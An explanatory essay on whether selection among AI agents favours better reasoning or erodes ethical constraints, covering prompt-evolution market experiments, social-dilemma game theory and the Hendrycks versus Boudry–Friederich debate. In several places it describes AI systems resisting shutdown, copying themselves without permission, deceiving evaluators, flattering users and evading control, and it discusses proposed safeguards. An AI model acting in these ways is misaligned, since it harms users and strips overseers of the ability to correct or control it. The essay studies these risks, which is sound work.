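# Evolution in populations of artificial agents: does selection favour better reasoners and ethical norms?

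## What does it mean for a population of artificial agents to evolve?

A population evolves when its make-up changes over time because some members leave more copies than others. The idea comes from biology, but it doesn't require genes or living things. Suppose a firm runs a thousand trading programs, scraps the ones that lose money and clones the ones that make it. Even if no individual program ever learns or changes how it trades, the group will trade differently a year later, because copies of the profitable programs will have replaced the others.

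What selection favours in a population of artificial agents is an open question. Competition might fill the population with agents that reason better. It might also drive out agents with scruples, since an agent that won't cheat will sometimes earn less than one that will. Most of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed in the 1970s. Classical game theory assigns each player a payoff and assumes that players reason their way to the highest one. As Traulsen and Hauert (2008) recount in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Maynard Smith and Price treated the payoff as reproductive success instead. Players in their model don't have to be rational, because strategies that earn more become more common through reproduction.

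### Three conditions

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the usual statement of when selection happens. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Recent work on AI shortens these to variation, heredity and differential propagation. Lewontin stressed that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes.

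His third principle is slightly too strong. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the counterexample of a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families. The next generation is taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. So the trait has to be heritable, but fitness (how fast a variant gets copied) doesn't. Similarly, if customers copy terse chatbots in January and stop caring about terseness in February, February's chatbots are still terser than January's.

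Godfrey-Smith also allows several things that might seem to rule artificial agents out. Variation need not be random. An engineer can modify an agent to make a specific improvement and selection can still act on the result, although selection then explains less of the outcome. He sees no important theoretical line between natural and artificial selection. Heredity can also be loose, since offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. Deleting bad agents without copying good ones is not enough, on his account, because culling is only part of natural selection.

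### What gets copied

The most obvious thing to copy is a model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces. But a perfect copy is a dead end. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model which reproduces by copying its own file replicates without evolving, because the copies never differ. (A population that starts out with several different files can still shift towards one of them. Then it stops.)

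New variation arises when people alter the copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files, and traces which ones descend from which. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, which looks like heredity, but the comparison used the models' descriptive tags and documentation, not their weights. Oddly for a family tree, two models fine-tuned (trained further on new data) from the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child. This is what one would expect if developers keep making the same kinds of change. A trend that comes from how variants arise, rather than from which of them succeed, is called mutation bias and is easy to mistake for selection.

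Language models also allow a kind of inheritance that takes far fewer resources, through the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each task. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built populations of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. The agents earned money by answering arithmetic problems. In one version of the market, agents were fined for wrong answers, and any agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Over 25 rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%.

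Selection may not explain all of that rise. In a control version, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy still went from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs that change was not statistically significant. It suggests that the model tends to write more careful prompts when asked to vary one. The gap between 94% and 67% is therefore a better measure of selection's effect than the full rise, and without such a control researchers can't separate that effect from the model's own tendency.

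A third option is to copy a strategy written as code. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models describe strategies for simple games in plain words and then turn each description into a short program, which produced 9,216 programs. These programs play the games without calling the language models, so running populations of hundreds takes little compute. Anyone can also read a strategy before using it.

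The same work also models a population in which users' choices spread. Each of 512 simulated users picks a language model and an attitude, Collective or Selfish, for the strategies the model will write. Users can tell each other which model and attitude they use and how well they are doing, but not what the program does, since most users wouldn't know. Heredity is loose because two users with the same setup may run quite different programs. Of these designs, this one is probably the closest to how people pick AI products, though it is still disputed whether deployed systems meet Lewontin's conditions at all.

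### Selection and learning

No agent in the arithmetic market got better at arithmetic. The agents had no memory, no feedback and no information about how the market paid. The population improved only because some prompts replaced others. An agent that notices its mistakes and changes how it acts is learning, which is a different process from evolution even if both lead to the same behaviour.

In language models, evolution has to be distinguished carefully from training, which itself looks like a process of trial and correction. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of a single model as development, comparable to the growth of an organism. In this framework, selection acts on trained models when people keep some, build successors from them, and abandon others. The framework is conditional on assumptions that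 the paper describes as more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market.

Learning and selection can also feed each other, if agents pass on what they have learned. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the cases in one model. In every generation the environment is in one of two states, and each state rewards one of two actions. Individuals that chose the wrong action leave no offspring. A lineage that always picks the same action dies out the first time the other one is right, so the fastest-growing lineage splits its members between the actions in proportion to how often each one pays. Now let those odds change:

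- Under selection alone each lineage keeps its inherited split, and the population adapts only as lineages that already happen to have a good split take over. If those are rare at the start, this can take arbitrarily long.
- If individuals adjust their split by learning and hand the adjusted version to their offspring, the wait for a rare lineage disappears.
- If they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, adaptation is faster again, provided that the learning works well enough.

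Most real populations of artificial agents will combine selection with learning. This is a reason to trust models of pure selection more for the direction in which competition pushes a population than for how long the change takes. Agents that learn also may not follow the path that selection alone would produce, because they may be learning towards a different target.

### Social dilemmas

Arithmetic has right answers, and an agent's score on it doesn't depend on what the others do. Ethics becomes a problem for selection where it does. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, for two players who choose at the same time. With the payoffs used here, a player earns:

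| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other player does: 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two defectors earn only 1 each, less than the 2 each they would earn by both cooperating. The payoffs are the same as if each player started with 1 and could give it away so that the other received 2.

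The game is a prisoner's dilemma whatever the exact figures, as long as cheating a cooperator gives a player the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating with a defector.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of n players holds one unit and either keeps it or pays it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor k, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who paid nothing. If c players contribute, then

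payoff = k·c/n for a contributor, and k·c/n + 1 for a free rider.

Willis and colleagues set k = 2, so each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, as in the table above. In a group of four, a lone free rider gets 2.5 while the three contributors get 1.5 each. A contributor gets back only k/n of its own unit, which is half with four players and about 3% with 64. The dilemma exists whenever k is larger than 1 and smaller than n, and for a fixed k it becomes more severe as the group grows.

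### Acts, norms and ethical constraints

"Cooperate" in these tables is only the name of a move. It doesn't indicate why a player makes that move, which could be for any of three different reasons.

Willis and colleagues motivate their experiments with an example in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service with limited capacity. If too many of them send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for everyone. An assistant that holds back for a minute has acted cooperatively, though it may have done so because holding back happened to suit its own user.

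A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and often enforce. The assistants' operators would have a norm if they all expected each other to stay below some number of requests per minute, and blocked or complained about those who went over. One assistant that limits its own requests doesn't make a norm, because a norm belongs to a group. A norm can also be bad, as when sellers expect each other to keep prices high and punish those who offer discounts.

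An ethical constraint is an individual agent's disposition to forgo some profitable actions because they harm others or break a norm. An assistant with such a constraint doesn't send a burst of requests, even when nobody is watching and its user would gain from it. By this definition, a constraint must sometimes require giving up a benefit, so an agent that behaves well only when it benefits from doing so is following a good strategy rather than a constraint.

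Selection acts on what agents do and the payoffs they receive. A constraint can therefore affect an agent's fitness only by ruling out actions and by changing how others respond to the agent. In the simplest models, others don't respond to what kind of agent they face, so an agent under an ethical constraint is just a player that always cooperates, and it does badly.

### The baseline: cooperators lose

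Suppose the agents in a very large population are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma above. A share x of them always cooperate and the rest always defect. A cooperator earns 2 if it meets another cooperator, which happens with probability x, and nothing otherwise, so its average payoff is 2x. A defector earns 3 with probability x and 1 with probability 1 − x, so its average payoff is 1 + 2x. Defectors earn 1 more on average, whatever x is.

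To turn payoffs into change, the standard tool is the replicator dynamics. It is an equation in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For two strategies it takes the form

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff),

and with a difference of −1 that is dx/dt = −x(1 − x). The factor x(1 − x) makes change fastest when the two types are equally common, and slow when one of them is rare. Each unit of time divides the ratio of cooperators to defectors by e, about 2.72. Starting from 90% cooperators:

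| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.80 | 2.80 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 77% | 1.54 | 2.54 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.28 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

The average payoff is 1 + x, so selection lowers it continuously as cooperation declines, from 1.9 to about 1.06. Defectors always earn more than cooperators do at the same moment, but from about time 2.6 onwards even they earn less than the cooperators did at the start. This happens because, under the equation, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average, whether that average is rising or falling.

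This assumes that the population is infinite, any two agents are equally likely to meet, agents never change their strategy, and payoff alone determines which agents are copied. The last assumption is somewhat doubtful for AI, because people may choose an agent for its price or its maker's reputation.

### Small populations and imitation

When there are few agents, chance can move the population off the smooth curve. This is usually modelled with the Moran process, in which one agent at a time is copied, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces another agent chosen at random. Suppose a population has nine cooperators and one defector, and fitness equals average payoff. The defector earns 3, while each cooperator meets eight cooperators and the defector and so averages about 1.78. The defector's chance of being the next to reproduce is then 3 in 19, or 16%, although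 it makes up only 10% of the population. Despite this advantage, it may well be replaced before it reproduces. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) runs this process on populations of twelve agents, whose strategies language models wrote as code, and repeats it 500 times for each condition because chance could lead a single run of such a small population to almost any outcome.

Agents or their users may also copy each other, with no births or deaths involved. In payoff-biased imitation, an agent looks at a randomly chosen peer and adopts the peer's strategy with a probability that rises with the peer's payoff advantage. The common formula, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took over from statistical physics, is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

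probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff))).

If a peer has the same payoff, an agent copies it with probability one half. The number β sets the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the probability is one half whatever the payoffs. At very large β, agents always copy a more successful peer and never a less successful one. At intermediate values, they sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake.

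With β = 1 and the payoff gap of 1 from the table, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches 73% of the time, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches 27% of the time. In a large population, cooperation declines along the same curve as before, at a little under half the speed. Willis and colleagues also use β = 1, but they first rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1. An agent who looks at a peer ahead by a tenth of that range then copies the peer 52.5% of the time, so the trend shows only over many comparisons.

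How much chance matters depends heavily on β. Traulsen and colleagues derive the probability that one type takes over completely, and calculate it for 20 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are each 1 higher than those above, which leaves the differences unchanged. In their example, each agent's payoff is the total from its 19 opponents, so defectors are ahead by 21 and even a small β matters. If 18 of the 20 agents cooperate at the start, their formula gives cooperation a 65% chance of taking over at β = 0.01, compared with 90% under chance alone. At β = 0.1, the probability is about 1.5%. A small community under weak competition could therefore keep its cooperators simply because selection had little effect.

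### Evolutionary stability

The replicator equation also has a resting point at x = 1, where everyone cooperates and there is no other strategy left to copy. It matters whether the population would return there after a disturbance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972. Once nearly everyone uses such a strategy, a rare alternative cannot invade. If nearly everyone plays S, a newcomer T dies out when S earns more against S than T does. If they earn the same against S, then S is stable only if it earns more against T than T earns against itself.

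In the prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation fails the test because a newcomer who defects earns 3 while everyone else earns 2. Universal defection passes because a lone cooperator earns 0 while everyone else earns 1.

A game can have more than one stable strategy. Swapping two numbers in the table, so that mutual cooperation yields 3 and defecting on a cooperator yields 2, turns the game into a stag hunt. Cooperation and defection are then both stable, and the population moves to whichever it is already closer to, with the dividing line at x = 1/2. In games with such a line, the outcome depends on where the population starts, so an established norm has some protection against being displaced.

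The prisoner's dilemma has no such line. The share of cooperators falls from any starting level, and they can persist only if the conditions change, for instance if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, or if defecting brings a penalty larger than the gain of 1.

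## Are AI systems already under natural selection?

Commercial AI comes close to meeting the conditions for selection. There are many models, developers usually build new ones on old ones, and customers keep some and abandon others. Researchers mostly accept this but disagree about what follows. A forecast depends heavily on whether selection among AI systems resembles selection among wild animals, which favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring, often at others' expense, or selection among dogs, which has largely favoured what their owners like.

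### The case for selfish machines

Hendrycks (2023) makes a more pessimistic forecast in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless as often selfish in this sense. He also applies the word to an AI that helps other AIs but not humans. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach, but also less alarming than the word suggests.

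Hendrycks supports the premise about selection by arguing that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions. He expects many AIs rather than a single all-powerful one, because armies, companies and individuals will each adapt systems to their own purposes. In his view, heredity can be very loose. A developer who trains a model from scratch still reuses architectures and data that worked before, and a firm that imitates a rival's product passes on that product's traits.

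The remaining condition is that systems differ in fitness. People adopt systems that are useful, or that only seem useful. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. Operators will switch off the first more often. Systems that are hard to switch off can therefore accumulate even if nobody wanted one.

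He applies the same reasoning to ethical constraints. Suppose most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. That agent has every option the others have, plus illegal ones that nobody will detect. It may rarely use them, but it earns more when it does, and competitors then copy the company's approach.

A shortcut that earns 10 if it goes unnoticed and brings a fine of 100 if it doesn't is profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. An agent that takes the shortcut only when the odds are good never does worse on average than one that refuses on principle, as long as it judges the odds correctly. Heavier fines can eliminate its advantage but can't make it do worse than the principled agent. For it to do worse, others would have to treat the two agents differently, for instance by refusing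 to deal with an agent known to calculate in this way. Hendrycks's example leaves out such responses, much as the simplest prisoner's dilemma does.

He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learn for themselves and perform far better, but even their makers don't fully understand them. So developers have traded a safety property for performance. This doesn't show that AIs have become more selfish, though, and researchers who faced no commercial competition would probably have switched to the better method too.

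Hendrycks argues that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection" rather than artificial selection, even though people decide which AIs to build and keep. He says the people in charge have little real choice, because a firm that picks the safest system over the most competitive one loses ground to firms that don't. For him, the only open question is how intense the selection pressure is. He thinks it rises with the variety of agents, the speed at which they adapt and the strength of economic or military rivalry.

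### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to establish that selection is happening, but then predicts selfishness from what biologists know about blind selection, in which no one is choosing. As Godfrey-Smith held, the difference between natural and artificial selection doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but Boudry and Friederich argue that it matters greatly for which traits evolve.

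Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main example of domestication. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed them, and over many generations this has made dogs meek and obedient. The process involved variation, heredity and differential reproduction throughout. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AIs fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

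The theory behind this is Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, from his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each population along several dimensions, including how faithfully its members replicate, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug are close to a textbook case, while a computer virus that copies itself without ever mutating is a marginal one.

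Boudry and Friederich place AI fairly far from the paradigm case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so traits spread between lineages as well as from parent to offspring. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly takes small steps. Above all, people with some foresight direct the process. They propose some of the variants and, more importantly, decide which to keep.

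Sideways borrowing offers less protection than this suggests. Payoff-biased imitation, in which agents copy others who earn higher payoffs, is entirely sideways, yet it eliminates cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma just as reproduction does. Borrowing makes a family tree harder to trace, but it may also spread a profitable trait faster. The case for domestication therefore rests mainly on the breeders' foresight, which Boudry and Friederich themselves treat as the most important dimension.

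They also warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Ramsey and Tao (2026) deny that selfishness is what makes evolving AI dangerous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich about domination, but argues that obedience itself can be dangerous. People select AI that pleases its users, so it tends to be sycophantic and may confirm unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make them more extreme.

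Hendrycks predicts sycophancy too. He lists it among the traits that could help an AI spread, since users who don't know better reward a system for agreeing with them. The rival theories therefore partly predict the same behaviour in the chatbots people use today, so a sycophantic chatbot is not evidence for one over the other.

### How much do the breeders control?

Hendrycks's point about competition still holds despite the comparison with dogs, because a breeder under commercial pressure may select for traits they would rather not select for. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to the history of aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt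 the airline. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades, despite predictions that competing operators would neglect safety.

These cases show that competition needn't erode safety. But airline passengers have a strong reason to demand safe planes, because they risk their own lives by flying. Market demand gives much weaker protection when the buyer doesn't bear the harm, as is true of some harms from AI. A company may be satisfied with an agent that overloads a shared service or deceives another firm's customers. In such cases, regulation and liability would have to create the pressure for safety that passengers' fear creates in aviation.

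Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can design rules around them. A general-purpose AI can cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed, and its inner workings are largely opaque. They reply that breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. That is true, but by their own account breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. They claim only that opacity doesn't push selection towards selfishness in particular.

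Deception is a harder problem for the domestication view, because an AI that understands how people select it might hide traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI which hides selfish motives must already have them, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would also need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

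Selection can favour misleading behaviour even when an AI has no motive to deceive, because people may reward such behaviour when they can't recognise it. Suppose reviewers can't check some of a model's answers, and rate confident wrong answers above honest admissions of doubt. If developers keep the model with the highest ratings, confident errors become more common. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats the problem formally for AIs that help design their successors. If deceiving human evaluators raises an AI's fitness, selection favours deception, though objective criteria for reproduction could reduce the effect.

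In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that a deployed language model gains nothing by misleading anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on doing so. This seems right for a single deployed copy, but less so for a series of models if user ratings or sales determine which ones a company builds on.

Selection might also produce AIs that partly serve humans and partly serve themselves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of humans and AIs that affect each other's growth. Behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI's immediate reproduction, but it can strengthen humans' capacity to support AI systems. The AIs in the model don't reason about human welfare or choose to cooperate, yet under some conditions selection favours a mixture of human-serving and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour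 alone. Mutual benefit doesn't ensure this result by itself, and under other conditions selection favours no alignment with human interests.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. The paper concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, essentially a form of domestication in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

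Real systems don't always fall neatly on one side. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version and tests the result on programming tasks, so the programs also get better at modifying themselves. At the other extreme is Tierra, a simulated world in which simple digital organisms copy themselves and compete for computing resources. It has produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, although people have always kept it inside a closed environment. It helps to ask separately who makes the copies and what determines which ones spread:

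| Case | What makes the copies | What determines which variants spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Dogs, when breeders let them mate | Owners' preferences |
| The arithmetic market | Experimenters, with a language model rewriting prompts | Profit, under rules the experimenters wrote |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A program, with a language model rewriting code | Mainly scores on tests that people chose |
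| Openly shared models | Anyone who downloads one | The differing aims of many users |
| Tierra | The digital organisms | Competition for memory and processing time |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard methods like the Darwin Gödel Machine as steps towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the long version of his PNAS commentary, that people still choose the tests and therefore the direction of evolution. Both descriptions are accurate, because people have automated the copying but still set the selection criteria. They could give up control over the copying or the criteria without giving up both.

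The *Evolvable AI* paper also challenges the comparison with dogs and cattle. Farmers select for milk or fur, which has little effect on whether they can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that has let humans control other species. Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that the programs now far outclass every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that ability brings a desire for dominance. But a chess program can only choose chess moves. Developers want general agents to write software and use other computers, so greater ability gives those agents more ways to evade control if something leads them to try.

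Anyone can copy and modify openly shared models. A firm may select a model for docility, and then a platform may select its descendants for holding users' attention, or criminals may select them for attacking computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares this situation to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred dogs and crops with no central plan. He suggests that all AIs are less likely to converge on one selfish type if the people selecting them have different aims.

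His argument works best when users' aims differ. If most users reward the same thing, such as winning customers at the lowest cost, many independent breeders can push in one direction as a single breeder would. He also grants that bad actors may breed harmful systems, but he blames their intentions rather than blind evolution. This leaves open how harmful the systems become.

### How near is uncontrolled copying?

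Hendrycks; Boudry and Friederich; and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry all expect grave danger if AIs reproduce, vary and compete over many generations without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed freely. They expect such AIs to resist people who try to modify them or switch them off.

Boudry even thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release such systems, by accident or on purpose. He agrees that they would be very hard to eliminate, since imperfect attempts to eradicate them favour the variants best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, with neither side winning for good, and he doubts that it would end in catastrophe.

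The disagreement is mainly about how far AI systems are from natural selection. Boudry considers current methods far from a Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission, though they acknowledge that this isn't yet a result of evolution. Such copying undercuts Boudry's description of AI as under "total domestication", but identical copies alone, as with Hintze's replicating models, would give selection no new variation to act on.

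Boudry is confident partly because he thinks a drive for self-preservation must either come from programmers or arise through thousands of generations of blind selection. But the number of generations may be a poor guide when variation isn't random. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute that publicised the *Evolvable AI* paper, notes that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. The arithmetic market changed greatly in only 25 rounds, although its rewritten prompts probably drew out an ability the model already had, which is a much smaller change than acquiring a new drive.

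The distinction between blind and guided selection is less reassuring if AIs come to direct their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that a superintelligent system would plan its changes, so its evolution would be guided, as breeding is. But the comparison with dogs was reassuring because the breeders were human, and here selection would follow the AI's criteria. Lo and Zhao add that such a system could influence how fast it improves, and might produce changes faster than people can assess whether they are safe.

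Müller and colleagues also argue that human-controlled breeding can go wrong by itself. As systems become more complex, people can test only how they behave, and behavioural tests miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will reveal no failure about 90% of the time. Over a million tasks in use, the model will fail about 100 times. Selection cannot remove the flaw either, because on most such tests the flawed model scores the same as one without the flaw.

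Boudry accepts that testers will mostly see only behaviour, and says this was true of all breeding until recently. That precedent doesn't make the problem small, because a developer may ship the same rare fault in every copy of a model, whereas a dog that bites once in its life harms only whoever is nearby.

Their other reason for acting early is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty shouldn't delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the harm done by holding a technology back, and cites the opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He notes that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the principle, accepts a version limited to irreversible catastrophes. The dispute then depends on whose estimate of catastrophe deserves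 trust. Boudry thinks machine learning experts often misjudge what it takes for a system to have goals of its own, and he would rather hear from biologists and psychologists on that subject, though two of the three people he is answering are biologists.

### Controlling reproduction

Despite their disagreement, the two sides want some of the same rules. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under absolute and complete centralised human control. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. People can support either measure without agreeing on how close the danger is. However, centralised control would require considerably more than a ban on release, because people already copy and modify openly shared models without asking anyone.

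A regulator would also need a way to recognise an evolving system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in the same journal, propose assessing whether a deployment contains a complete evolutionary loop. They would check for:

- autonomous copying, or the creation of new instances;
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and pass to later versions;
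- ways to produce variants, such as rewriting, further training or merging models;
- selection pressures, including rewards, market performance and evasion of controls;
- access to an environment, for instance through browsers or cloud computing.

This would catch some cases that a test of the model alone would miss. In the arithmetic market, only the prompts evolved, and the main items on this checklist that the market lacked were autonomous copying and access to the outside world.

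Rana and Singh would then attach fixed limits to release. For example, an agent couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke each variant. Such limits address the ecosystem scenario but do little about a company that keeps full control of copying and breeds for the wrong trait. Their requirement that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models would probably be more useful there. An auditor could use these records to check which variants a company kept and compare their behaviour with that of the variants it dropped.

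## Which traits does competition change that nobody rewarded?

Someone who controls which agents get copied can still end up with traits they never chose, because selecting for one trait also shifts any other trait that tends to come with it. For example, a developer who keeps the cheapest agents may also get careless ones. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by running their arithmetic market under a second payment rule.

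As before, twenty Claude agents each answer one problem a round, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brings a fine of 500. In the token market, mistakes cost nothing, but an agent pays 1 unit for every token it writes. (Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that language models produce and that providers usually charge for.) Rewritten copies of profitable agents still replace bankrupt ones, while in the control chance decides who leaves and who gets copied. Each version ran ten times, with these average results:

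| | Accuracy market | Token market | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers, round 1 → round 25** | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| **Tokens per answer, round 1 → round 25** | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| **Founding lineages left, out of 20** | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| **Largest lineage's share of final population** | 47% | 93% | 32% |

At the start, agents lose money at about the same rate in both markets. An agent in the accuracy market loses money if it gets fewer than 80% of its answers right, and at 37% it loses 215 units a round on average. An agent in the token market loses money if it writes more than 100 tokens, and at 309 tokens it loses 209. Either agent goes bankrupt in about the fifth round. By round 25, the average agent makes a profit of 70 a round in the accuracy market but still loses 60 in the token market.

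The token market neither rewarded nor penalised correct answers. If nothing else had affected accuracy, it should have risen as it did in the control, but it fell to 10%.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell because it is correlated with length. Biologists have long known that selection on one trait can change another, and Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate the two effects. The immediate change in a trait, as CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* explains, depends on how the traits under study affect fitness and on how they correlate with each other. In the simplest case there are two traits and only the first affects fitness. Then, among the individuals that selection picks as parents,

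shift in the second trait = r × shift in the first trait,

where r is the correlation between the traits, from −1 to 1, and each shift is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a trait varies. How much of the shift reaches the next generation depends on heredity.

Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment. If the parents chosen in the market use one standard deviation fewer tokens than average, the formula predicts that they will be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate, even if nobody checks their answers. The correlation was almost as strong in the control (0.78), so selection didn't create it.

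It comes from how the model does arithmetic. Language models are bad at multiplying large numbers in one step and much better when they write out the intermediate steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without long reasoning added numbers well but multiplied them very poorly. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off Claude's extended thinking, a separate mode for reasoning before the answer, so an agent could only work through the steps in its reply.

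Training a single model can produce the same trade-off. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small Llama model received a small penalty for every token it wrote. After 50 training steps, its answers to school maths problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that a model under similar pressure could start giving wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning, because a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one.

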